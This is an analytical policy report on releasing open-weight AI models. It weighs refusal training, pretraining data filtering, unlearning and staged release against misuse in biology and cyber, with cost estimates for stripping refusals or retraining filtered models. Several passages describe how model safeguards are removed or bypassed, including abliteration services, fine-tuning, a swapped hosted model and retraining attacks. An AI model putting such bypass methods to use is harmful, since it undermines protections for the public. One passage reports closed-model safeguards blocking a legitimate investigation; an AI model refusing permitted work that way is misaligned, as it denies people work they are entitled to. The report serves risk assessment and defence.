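The choice between those standards depends on how people treat a small chance of a very large harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, most of whom had doctorates, how likely a human-caused epidemic would be in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. If such an epidemic killed a million people, the additional 1.2 percentage points would amount to 12,000 expected deaths a year. If open-weight models accounted for only a tenth of that increase, they would still add 1,200 expected deaths a year, even though almost every year would pass without such an epidemic.

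Those estimates are opinions about an event with almost no track record, and other surveys give quite different impressions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes dangerous AI capabilities as a low-probability, high-impact risk. But Alsumaria reports that the study's respondents gave a 12% chance that such capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That figure covers more than biology, and a catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

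Someone who expects laboratory barriers to keep stopping attackers could reasonably estimate a far lower added risk from open-weight models and accept refusal training as a safeguard for now. But if a developer waits for clear evidence of uplift, that evidence might be an attack, and by then the weights could not be recalled. The precautionary standard is therefore easier to defend in biology than in chemistry for models at the current frontier of open release, because the worst outcome in chemistry is probably smaller.

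## What do refusals still do in a model that is already dangerous?

Refusals in a dangerous open-weight model still stop some casual misuse, especially by people who use it through an online service instead of running it themselves. They do very little to stop anyone determined to misuse the model. The professor who told CBS News that safeguards on open weights are "effectively meaningless" was right about the people who could do the most harm, but too pessimistic about everyone else.

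### The hardware barrier

To run a model, a computer has to load its weights into memory, preferably the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights. Storing each one less precisely shrinks the model, but heavy compression makes its answers noticeably worse. Cornelißen gives these sizes:

| Version of GLM-5.3 | Memory for the weights |
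|---|---|
| Full precision (16 bits per weight) | 1,508 GB |
| 8-bit | 801 GB |
| 4-bit | 467 GB |
| Heavily compressed | 254 GB |
| Most compressed | 217 GB |

A top gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so even the most compressed version would need about seven cards' worth. According to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, the 8-bit version fits on eight high-end data-center processors, while the full-precision version needs several servers. Cornelißen concludes that the model suits hosting companies and firms with their own GPU clusters rather than a developer's own computer.

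Many people therefore use large open-weight models through hosts, companies that run the models and charge for access. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that businesses often use open-weight models this way. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. Hosted use has become large, but these figures don't show what share of misusers rely on it.

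A host's customers do not hold the weights, so the refusals usually stay in place unless the host removes them. But some hosts let customers fine-tune models, and Tse and colleagues warn that this can override a model's safeguards. A host can still apply most of the controls that the developer gave up by publishing the weights, such as filters and account bans. Tse and colleagues think the main remaining places to apply such controls are hosts and the sites that distribute weights.

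How much protection this gives depends on the host. If the host adds no controls of its own, the model's refusals are the only safeguard, and simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's refusals in most of Anthropic's tests. Hosts can also lose control of what they serve. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that an attacker replaced a model on Prime Intellect's service with a copy that had its refusals removed but scored the same on capability tests.

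Z.ai's license gives it some control over the largest hosts. Cornelißen reports that a company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months must pass a Z.ai safety review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Smaller hosts don't need this review, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard open-source license without this condition.

### What erodes the barrier

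Compression is quick. Converting GLM 5.3 took 292 seconds and reduced it from 1,506.7 GB to 465 GB, according to the documentation for the compressed version (*GLM 5.3 NVFP4*, 2026). Anyone can compress a copy without refusals in the same way and post it, so only one person has to do the work.

Software can also reduce the need for expensive memory. Many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion weights for each token. A program can keep the rest in cheaper, slower memory and load them as needed. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) presents one such technique but still describes limited GPU memory as a key barrier to running open models privately.

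That paper is about organizations that must answer many users quickly. An attacker developing an exploit alone on their own computer can let a slow model run overnight, so they need less powerful hardware than a business serving customers.

Attackers can also rent servers instead of buying them. The Tom's Hardware calculation for GLM-5.3 implies a price of about $32 an hour for eight processors. Renting leaves payment records, though, which might deter an attacker who wants to stay anonymous. Organizations with steady demand may save money by running a model themselves. *Thomson* (2026) describes one that paid 19.7% less for GLM-5.2 than outside hosts would have charged. That organization handled millions of requests, so an occasional user is unlikely to save as much.

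Some hosts remove the refusals themselves. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, through a website and an API, so customers don't need the hardware to run it. Its co-founder says the service helps defenders imitate attackers. Customers can add their own safeguards, and the company says it is working on preventing violence, but it does not yet have robust identity checks. Authorities could still shut the service down or demand its records, which they cannot do with a model on a private machine.

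Finally, smaller models are catching up. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that one 32 GB card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on short cyber tasks, so his forecast implies a lag of nearly two years behind closed models.

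Both figures are rough, and Osman's is one practitioner's guess. But the newest models can remain expensive to run while any fixed level of ability becomes cheap. If GLM-5.3 is already dangerous, the cost of running it today offers only temporary protection, because a later model with the same abilities will need much less hardware.

### Do small obstacles stop a determined attacker?

Someone who wants GLM-5.3 without its refusals can spend a few thousand dollars removing them or download an already modified copy for free. Whether the expense deters anyone depends on what the rest of the attack costs and what the attacker expects to gain.

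Suppose 400 people are each considering a cyberattack that would cost them $100,000. Their expected gains are spread evenly between zero and $400,000. The 300 who expect to gain more than $100,000 go ahead. If removing refusals adds $5,000 to the cost, only five of the 300 drop out.

Suppose another 400 people are considering a small fraud that would cost $500, with expected gains spread evenly between zero and $2,000. Again, 300 would go ahead, but an extra cost of $5,000 would stop them all. The table shows how many of the 300 would drop out at different extra costs. All the numbers are illustrative.

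| Extra cost | Large attack | Small fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (free stripped copy on hardware they own) | 0 | 0 |
| $20 (access through a host that removes refusals) | 0 | 4 |
| $5,000 (removing the refusals themselves) | 5 | 300 |
| $50,000 (buying hardware) | 50 | 300 |

Removing refusals is a serious expense only for the small fraudsters, and they can avoid it by using a copy from which someone else has already removed them. Hardware is a bigger obstacle to the large attack, but it stops only a sixth of the people planning one. A group that carries out many attacks can also spread either cost across them, so that $5,000 over 100 attacks comes to $50 each.

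The more capable a model is, the easier it is to justify the expense of removing its refusals. Spending $5,000 on removal uses up half the saving if the model saves an attacker $10,000 in skilled labor, but only a twentieth if it saves $100,000. The cost of removal would have to rise with the model's usefulness to keep deterring the same people.

Financial incentives are a poor predictor of what people who want to kill will do. For someone planning months of laboratory work, spending an afternoon looking for a copy of the model with its refusals removed is a minor delay. This supports the harm model's assumption that nearly all determined misusers would get such a copy.

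Refusals provide almost no protection against determined attackers, but they may still stop some, because people don't always act rationally. Someone with a strong motive but little technical knowledge might give up after a few refusals, never learn that copies with the refusal training removed exist, or distrust a file posted by a stranger.

### Do refusals give false assurance?

Even weak protection may not be better than none, because refusals can mislead the people who decide whether to release a model. They may take a low rate of harmful answers as evidence that publishing the weights is safe, although that rate applies only to the model with its refusal training intact.

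In biology, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored high for refusing direct requests for harm but refused none of SaferAI's dual-use tasks. A reader who saw only the first result could be reassured, and neither result measures what a copy with its refusals removed could do. Tse and colleagues warn that some tests of whether refusals survive further training make safeguards look more durable than they are, and they want developers to treat estimates of the remaining risk as correspondingly uncertain.

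The objection also concerns effort, because a safety team that works on improving refusals has less time for safeguards that are harder to remove. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* listed full-access audits and keeping harmful material out of the training data among the most important measures for open-weight models. In a full-access audit, evaluators can alter the weights to find out how much harm a modified model could do. These priorities were the best guesses of the institute's researchers, who added that future work could change them.

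Timing could make this problem worse. Developers have to filter the data before pretraining but can add refusals near the end of training. A team that counts on refusals may discover only after pretraining that its model is dangerous, when starting again would be very expensive. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to estimate the safety gap before training begins and to plan the model's size and safeguards around it.

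The usual reply is that refusal training takes few resources and does not prevent a developer from using other safeguards. A developer that also offers its model through its own app or API needs refusals there anyway, so leaving them in the published weights requires almost nothing extra. The UK AI Security Institute found no measure that guarantees safety but argued that several together can meaningfully reduce the risk.

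This reply largely answers the worry about effort, provided the developer does fund the other safeguards. It is unclear whether refusals have displaced them in practice. The reply does not answer the worry about misleading scores, because a safeguard that takes little effort can mislead as easily as one that takes a lot. Developers can fix that problem by publishing results for a copy with the refusals removed next to the refusal rate, so that nobody has to infer one from the other.

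### Worth doing, but not enough to justify release

Refusals still deter casual misusers who would not bother to look for a copy without them. They also prevent accidents, such as a company's chatbot giving a customer dangerous instructions. But refusals can obstruct legitimate work. CBS News reported that closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, so the company turned to open models.

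Refusals can prevent harm without justifying release, because the release decision depends on how much harm remains. In the worked example, refusals prevented more harm in the strong model than in the weak one, but the harm that remained was far above the limit.

The AI company Thinking Machines assessed the risk of releasing its open-weight Inkling models in 2026 by testing versions trained to comply with harmful requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the company, states that refusal behavior "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once weights are public. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks, these versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Based on these results and its other tests, the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

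That conclusion depended on Inkling being no more dangerous than models already in circulation, not on its refusals working. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. A developer whose model would give attackers substantial new help once its refusals were removed could not use the same argument. It could still include refusals for the sake of ordinary users, but would need another reason to publish the weights.

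## Can developers remove the dangerous capability instead?

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the training data. In biology, this filtering withstands far more tampering than safeguards added later. But the most detailed evidence comes from a small model, and a filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. Cyber skill is much harder to leave out. When Moonshot AI tried to leave it out in October 2026, its new model kept about five sixths of its improvement over its predecessor on Moonshot's own test.

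### What each approach leaves in the weights

*Tamper resistance* is how much effort someone with the model's weights needs to undo a safeguard. Ordinary refusals have very little. Developers can try to increase it by hardening the refusals, making the model unlearn dangerous knowledge, or filtering that knowledge out of the pretraining data.

Developers harden refusals so that they survive further training. Ideally, removing them would take almost as much work as training the model again. Hardening leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, whereas unlearning tries to remove it. After pretraining, the developer trains the model to lose its ability to answer certain questions, so that someone who gets past the refusals finds nothing useful. In tests, researchers have repeatedly undone both kinds of safeguard, usually within a few hundred steps of further training (each step is one small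 update to the weights).

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these methods fail because training a finished model rarely changes its knowledge deeply. Tse and colleagues likewise write that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

*Pretraining filtering* keeps hazardous material out of the training data, so an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and has to teach the model or give it the information.

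| Approach | What stays in the weights | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened refusals | all the hazardous knowledge | undo the refusals |
| Unlearning | much of the knowledge, in a form that is harder to reach | bring the knowledge back |
| Pretraining filtering | what the filter missed and what the model can work out | teach the model or supply the missing text |

### Making a model hard to teach

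*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an unlearning method intended to make a model resist learning forbidden skills later. The paper distinguishes what a model can do at release from how quickly it would learn such a skill afterward. Ordinary unlearning lowers the model's current ability but may leave it able to learn the skill just as easily.

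They showed the problem with a model of 2 billion weights and facts it had never seen about fictional authors. They applied four existing unlearning methods using some of the facts, then trained the model on other facts about the same authors. With one method, the model's score on a measure of how much it could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 after this training. With another, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.326.

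Li and colleagues' mathematical argument covers a single small step of training. In that step, the forbidden skill can grow by at most roughly the product of three factors: the size of the step, how sensitive the skill is to changes in the weights, and the strength of the training signal in the parts of the model that matter for the skill. Ordinary unlearning doesn't limit that signal. They therefore train a disposable copy of the model on sample material to find which parts change most, then adjust those parts of the original so that later training barely affects them.

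In a preliminary experiment, the researchers blocked training updates to the 10% of internal units the disposable copy had picked out. This cut learning by about 24%, so most of it continued through the remaining units. The full method resisted retraining better than existing unlearning methods across several model families and two standard tests, one of which covers hazardous knowledge.

That is a low standard, given how easily the existing methods fail. The mathematical limit also covers only one step, while an attacker can take thousands. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model remains useful for ordinary work, but someone who wants a single harmful skill might not care about that. Preemptive unlearning is promising, but a developer could not yet rely on it when deciding whether to publish a dangerous model.

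### Training a model that never read the material

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model would be harder to make dangerous if it had never read about hazardous biology. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but differed in whether, and how strictly, the researchers had filtered the text.

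#### How the filter worked

A simple program first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", which an AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology topics. About 92% of the searched documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and stayed in the training data without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small AI classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, including biology documents that experts had labeled.

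The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The amount of computation it needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the percentage should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same data.

The stricter filter used only the list of terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final part that contained more specialized material. The weaker filter was the same for the main part but used the classifier in the final part, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

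#### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions. They stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of them right. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so that score is weaker evidence of hazardous knowledge than it appears.

They therefore made two stricter tests. The first kept only the 868 multiple-choice questions that other AI models could not guess from the answer options alone. The second, with 1,076 questions, made the model judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but somewhat higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a trained model processes hazardous text.

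The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard tests.

#### How well the filter resisted tampering

O'Brien and colleagues tested tamper resistance by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology topics, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards. They also gained no hazardous knowledge from further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, although the same training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

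One other kind of tampering did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not when the models judged each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that it taught the models to guess better without giving them new knowledge.

This is strong evidence that filtering outlasts the alternatives, because the researchers could compare otherwise identical models. It doesn't show how much filtering would reduce uplift, because the questions test factual knowledge and even the unfiltered model was too weak to help anyone much. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a better attack might have succeeded.

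### When someone supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still use information it reads in a prompt or finds online. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when they could read the summary. Circuit breaking prevented them from using the summary this way, and a filtered model with circuit breaking resisted the attacks best overall. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

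O'Brien and colleagues argue that this may not matter much, because a person using a model with a search tool could find the same hazardous documents without it, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about a small model that repeats what a summary says, but it is weaker for a large model that can read dozens of papers, reconcile them and explain why an experiment failed. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, web search produced nearly all of the gain in practical laboratory knowledge.

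The benefit of filtering may therefore shrink as models get better at reading. It may last longest for scattered information that a person would struggle to assemble. Filtering probably makes little difference for obscure information that is unlikely to have been in the training data anyway.

### Larger models and finer filters

Developers have trained larger models on filtered data, but these models don't show whether the *Deep Ignorance* results hold at larger sizes. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Without its refusals, that version still scored far above experts on long questions about creating biological threats. The same model trained on unfiltered data might have scored higher, but OpenAI's study did not include one.

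O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders therefore cannot treat a developer's claim to have filtered its data as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defenses and cite three studies from 2025, including *Deep Ignorance*. Another of the three filtered out toxic and other generally harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from that study, the filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain than the unfiltered ones.

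They suggest the difference comes from what the filter targets. Specialist facts appear in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents is unlikely to learn the facts. A tendency, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere in its training data. Some exposure to bad examples may even help a model learn what to avoid.

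More precise filters would discard less of the useful text. In the final part of pretraining, the classifier classified nearly half of the documents caught by the list of terms as harmless, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Tse and colleagues also describe newer work that tries to confine selected capabilities to separate modules during pretraining. A developer could then leave a module out of the public release and keep it for vetted users. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

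Tse and colleagues point out that research has not yet established which training material produces which capabilities. A better classifier would not solve this more basic problem, because a filter can be very accurate at finding documents about a subject and still miss the ones that teach the model the dangerous skill.

### Why cyber skill is harder to filter out

Much of what an attacker needs to know is also ordinary programming knowledge. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read code closely and notice where it could go wrong, as any programmer does when fixing a bug. To build an exploit, it has to understand in detail how a program uses memory. A developer could remove hacking tutorials from the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would ruin the model's ability to program.

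A model also learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and training strengthens whatever worked. It can discover techniques this way that weren't in any document it was trained on. Filtering the pretraining data can't prevent this, and GLM-5.3 gained its cyber skill entirely in post-training.

Cyber also suits this kind of practice because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, reward the model, and let it try again. Biology experiments are much slower, and a person has to carry them out. Reinforcement learning can still improve a model's reasoning about biology, but it is less likely to supply practical details missing from its training data.

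### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to The Indian Express, Moonshot tried to address both sources of cyber skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related data from its training material and cyber tasks from its reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that push the limits of cyber capability. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company offered the model through its API on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4.

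kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Belarusian trade-press report, explains why the company acted. The model had become better at finding vulnerabilities as Moonshot increased the amount of post-training, and Moonshot attributed this to the cyber material and practice tasks. It then compared the filtered model with a version that had kept them. The test, called xdev-bench-hard, uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and in two programs that run JavaScript, the main programming language of the web.

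The table combines these results with scores from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese report whose figures appear to come from Moonshot. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score instead comes from the British and American government assessment in July.

| Model | Moonshot's own test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% | 74.7% |
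| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 100% |

The filtering reduced the new model's gain over Kimi K3 on Moonshot's test by about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7. This suggests that most of the new cyber skill came from general training in coding and long tasks. For example, the model's score on a test of working in a computer terminal rose from 13% to 65.7%.

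Counting failures in the same results makes filtering look somewhat more effective. The filtered model failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also scored near the maximum, so a harder test might have shown a wider gap.

Moonshot may have started filtering too late to have more effect. According to IT之家, it built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. If so, anything K3 had already learned about hacking was still in the weights, and Moonshot could only limit what the model learned next. A developer that filtered the data from the beginning might get a better result, though hacking skills would still overlap with ordinary programming.

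The ExploitBench score is more worrying than Moonshot's own comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 20 points above GLM-5.3 and within two points of the average for the leading US models in July. These figures support Moonshot's statement, reported by Metro Libre, that the model remains below the most advanced closed models in cybersecurity. But the model is well above the level at which refusals had already stopped giving meaningful protection.

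The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's results when the company announced the model. Moonshot's test is also private, and some of its rankings are odd. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat GLM-5.3 by almost 29 points, although GLM-5.3 had done better on Anthropic's test of taking full control of a program. Moonshot appears to have tested a later version of the DeepSeek model, which could explain the difference. The tests may also measure different skills.

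TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the filtered model is available on Hugging Face, so outsiders can now check it. They would need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because it shows how little the filtering achieved, which readers couldn't have learned from the filtered model's score alone.

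### What filtering costs legitimate users

The *Deep Ignorance* models lost nothing measurable outside biology, but the tests give little evidence about the people most likely to notice a loss. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of ordinary knowledge because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous material. A vaccine researcher needs many of the documents that the filter removed. The team also chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they warn that losing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

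Biologists can give a filtered model the papers they are working from, which restores some of what filtering took away. The weakness that helps an attacker therefore also makes filtering less of a hindrance to everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research and give only trusted users access to the database. That wouldn't work as a safeguard for a published model, since its users can supply whatever text they like.

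Security staff have a harder problem because they need the model's skill and can't replace it with a few documents. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organizations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for that work. The test covers both finding and exploiting flaws, so its single score doesn't show which ability declined. Filtering would be much easier to justify if it mainly reduced the model's ability to exploit flaws, which defenders need less often.

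Defenders can use a more capable closed model instead, if its provider accepts them as customers and its safeguards don't block their work. Those who can't send their code to an outside company have fewer options. A developer could also keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted security teams and publish only the filtered one.

### What it costs to teach the capability back

Computing power is a minor obstacle. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $140 at the rate of roughly $4 per processor per hour implied by the Tom's Hardware calculation for GLM-5.3.

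A larger model costs more to retrain. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, about 15 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models use. Training it on the same amount of text would cost around $2,000 at the same price and efficiency. The true cost would be higher because an attacker would need many processors to hold the weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision.

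That would pay for an attempt, but the attempt in *Deep Ignorance* failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is a fairly small amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. The hazardous-knowledge questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They estimate that collecting suitable material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

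An attacker would save money by not needing test questions, but would spend more to get material more dangerous than the study's fairly harmless substitutes. Nobody knows how much of that material it would take to make a filtered model useful for an attack. Even so, tens of thousands of dollars is well within the budget OpenAI assumed for a capable attacker of gpt-oss.

An attacker could get the training material more easily by having an unfiltered open-weight model, with its refusals removed, write explanations and worked examples, then training the filtered model on them. But an attacker who has an unfiltered model of similar ability hardly needs the filtered one. This method would mainly appeal to someone who wanted to combine an older model's knowledge with a newer model's stronger reasoning.

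In cybersecurity, an attacker can train a model on practice tasks built from published vulnerabilities and grade the results automatically. The contrast between gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 showed that the outcome of such training is hard to predict, but Kimi K3.1 Pro might need little of it because it has kept most of the skill.

### Does filtering move the crossover?

In the worked example, a safeguard that cut the determined group's uplift tenfold raised the crossover from about 0.095 to 0.95 percentage points. That assumed nobody could reverse the cut. Suppose instead that some of the determined people who have a copy without refusals can also get one that someone has taught the missing material. If *q* is their share, the crossover becomes:

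crossover = 0.095 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × q)

| Share with a retrained copy (q) | Determined group's uplift at the crossover, before the cut |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 points |
| 10% | 0.50 points |
| 50% | 0.17 points |
| All | 0.095 points |

The filter loses about half its benefit if only one in ten determined people gets a retrained copy. Anyone who retrains a model can post the result, as people already do with copies whose refusals they have removed. A filtered model is protected because few people have the expertise and material to retrain it, and those few may not want to share the result.

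Filtering therefore probably delays the crossover in biology, as long as retrained copies stay rare. Developers should not expect the delay to last indefinitely, because models will get better at using text that someone supplies, and another developer may publish an equally capable unfiltered model. The delay is still worth having if governments and companies use it to improve defenses such as the screening of DNA orders.

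In cyber, the effect of filtering looks small. If filtering reduced uplift by a sixth, as it did the improvement on Moonshot's test, the crossover in the example would rise only from 0.095 to about 0.11 percentage points. Test scores are a poor measure of uplift, but filtering would have to reduce uplift by far more than the scores suggest to change the result much. Kimi K3 was about three months old when Moonshot announced its successor, and the 9.5 points that filtering removed equal two or three weeks of progress at that pace. The last few points on a test are usually the slowest to gain, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

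Moonshot could better defend the release by comparing the model with those attackers already had. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, scored higher than the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, which suggests that the release added little. The ExploitBench results suggest otherwise, because Kimi K3.1 Pro far outscored GLM-5.3, which CAISI had called the most cyber-capable open-weight model only weeks before. Either way, filtering did not make the remaining risk clearly acceptable.

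## When is it better to delay or withhold the weights?

Delaying or withholding the weights makes most sense when a copy stripped of its refusal training would give attackers much more help than they can already get, and when defenders can use the extra time. It makes less sense when another developer is about to publish a comparable model. The length of the delay also matters. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's cyber capabilities, but that was probably too short to change much.

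### The options between full release and none

*Staged release* means giving access first to vetted users or through a hosted service, and publishing the weights later or not at all. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should often ask which release channel suits a model, rather than whether to release it. The options differ most in what the developer still controls after the weights are stolen, leaked or published.

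| Option | What the developer controls at first | What it still controls once a copy is out |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | filters, accounts, updates and withdrawal | its own service, but not the stolen copy |
| Vetted access | the same, plus who may use the model and for what | its own service and its contracts with approved users |
| Delayed weights | everything until publication | almost nothing |
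| Smaller or filtered version | the full model, which stays private | the full model, but not the published version |
| License conditions | what law-abiding companies do with the weights | a legal claim against users it can identify |

Vetted access is much safer when approved users work on the developer's servers than when they download the weights, because one careless or dishonest recipient can make the model public. But some research, such as work on how a model represents knowledge internally, requires the weights themselves.

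Publishing a smaller version helps only if that version is much less dangerous. GLM-5.3-Flash has fewer than half as many weights as GLM-5.3, yet Kumari reports that Flash built a working browser exploit in Anthropic's tests. Flash also spread faster, and by September 2 noze had counted 441,348 downloads of it and 94,403 of the full model.

License conditions bind companies that have something to lose in court. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people alter a model and upload it again. They also describe early research on encrypted weights that would run only after an authorized party unlocked them, which could give developers some control after publication. Nobody has yet demonstrated this method on a frontier model.

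### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. In the launch post, quoted in a press report reposted by traeai, the company wrote that the model's cyber abilities could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks". Z.ai said it was therefore taking "a staged approach to release".

During the wait, customers could use the model through Z.ai's coding products and API. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, and eWeek reports that Z.ai limited sensitive exploit functions to trusted users. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Axios reports that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs if their maintainers asked. Z.ai also acknowledged that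 it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

According to Cornelißen, Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash on August 27 and the full model on August 28. The full model's weights may have appeared before Z.ai announced them, since noze dates them to August 25.

The license for the full model allows almost any use, including modification and sale, but hosts with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review whose scope and method Z.ai decides. Even these companies don't need the review, noze points out, if they only build the model into particular features of a product or pass requests to another host. The condition therefore covers a few of the most visible companies in the industry, while a small host can remove the refusals and sell access to the result without a review.

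### What can two weeks achieve?

Two weeks of work on refusals does almost nothing to prevent misuse by people who remove them. There is also little sign that it made the released model harder to misuse by accident or on impulse, as it could have. The Straits Times reports that the published model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, despite the extra safety testing. The screening and monitoring systems protect only Z.ai's own service.

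The delay could still have been useful if it gave Z.ai a chance to change its mind. A developer that tests a copy with the refusal training removed and finds it too dangerous can postpone publication again or publish only a smaller version. But Z.ai had already announced a rough release date, which would have made either choice awkward. Its model card lists scores on many capability tests but gives no findings from the safety evaluation. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

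Outside testers can also use such a window. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI were able to test the model before then, but they produced only a preliminary assessment. CAISI completed its full assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, and released its assessment of GLM-5.3 about 20 days after that model's weights came out. Two weeks therefore seems too short for a thorough government evaluation unless the testers start before the announcement.

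Two weeks is also too short for most software repairs. At launch, only 53 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities that Z.ai had reported in open-source projects were public, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Thousands stayed confidential while Z.ai notified the affected projects. Some of these may already have had patches. But even if the number of public disclosures had grown tenfold in the following two weeks, only 22% of the vulnerabilities would have been public. Users would still have had to install the patches.

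Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave trusted defenders a longer head start through early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, and a count of flaws found doesn't show how many people were protected. Still, finding those flaws first is a more plausible benefit than anything Z.ai has reported from its two weeks.

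*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai's restrictions ended the day it published the weights, while the two closed companies can keep theirs for as long as they think necessary.

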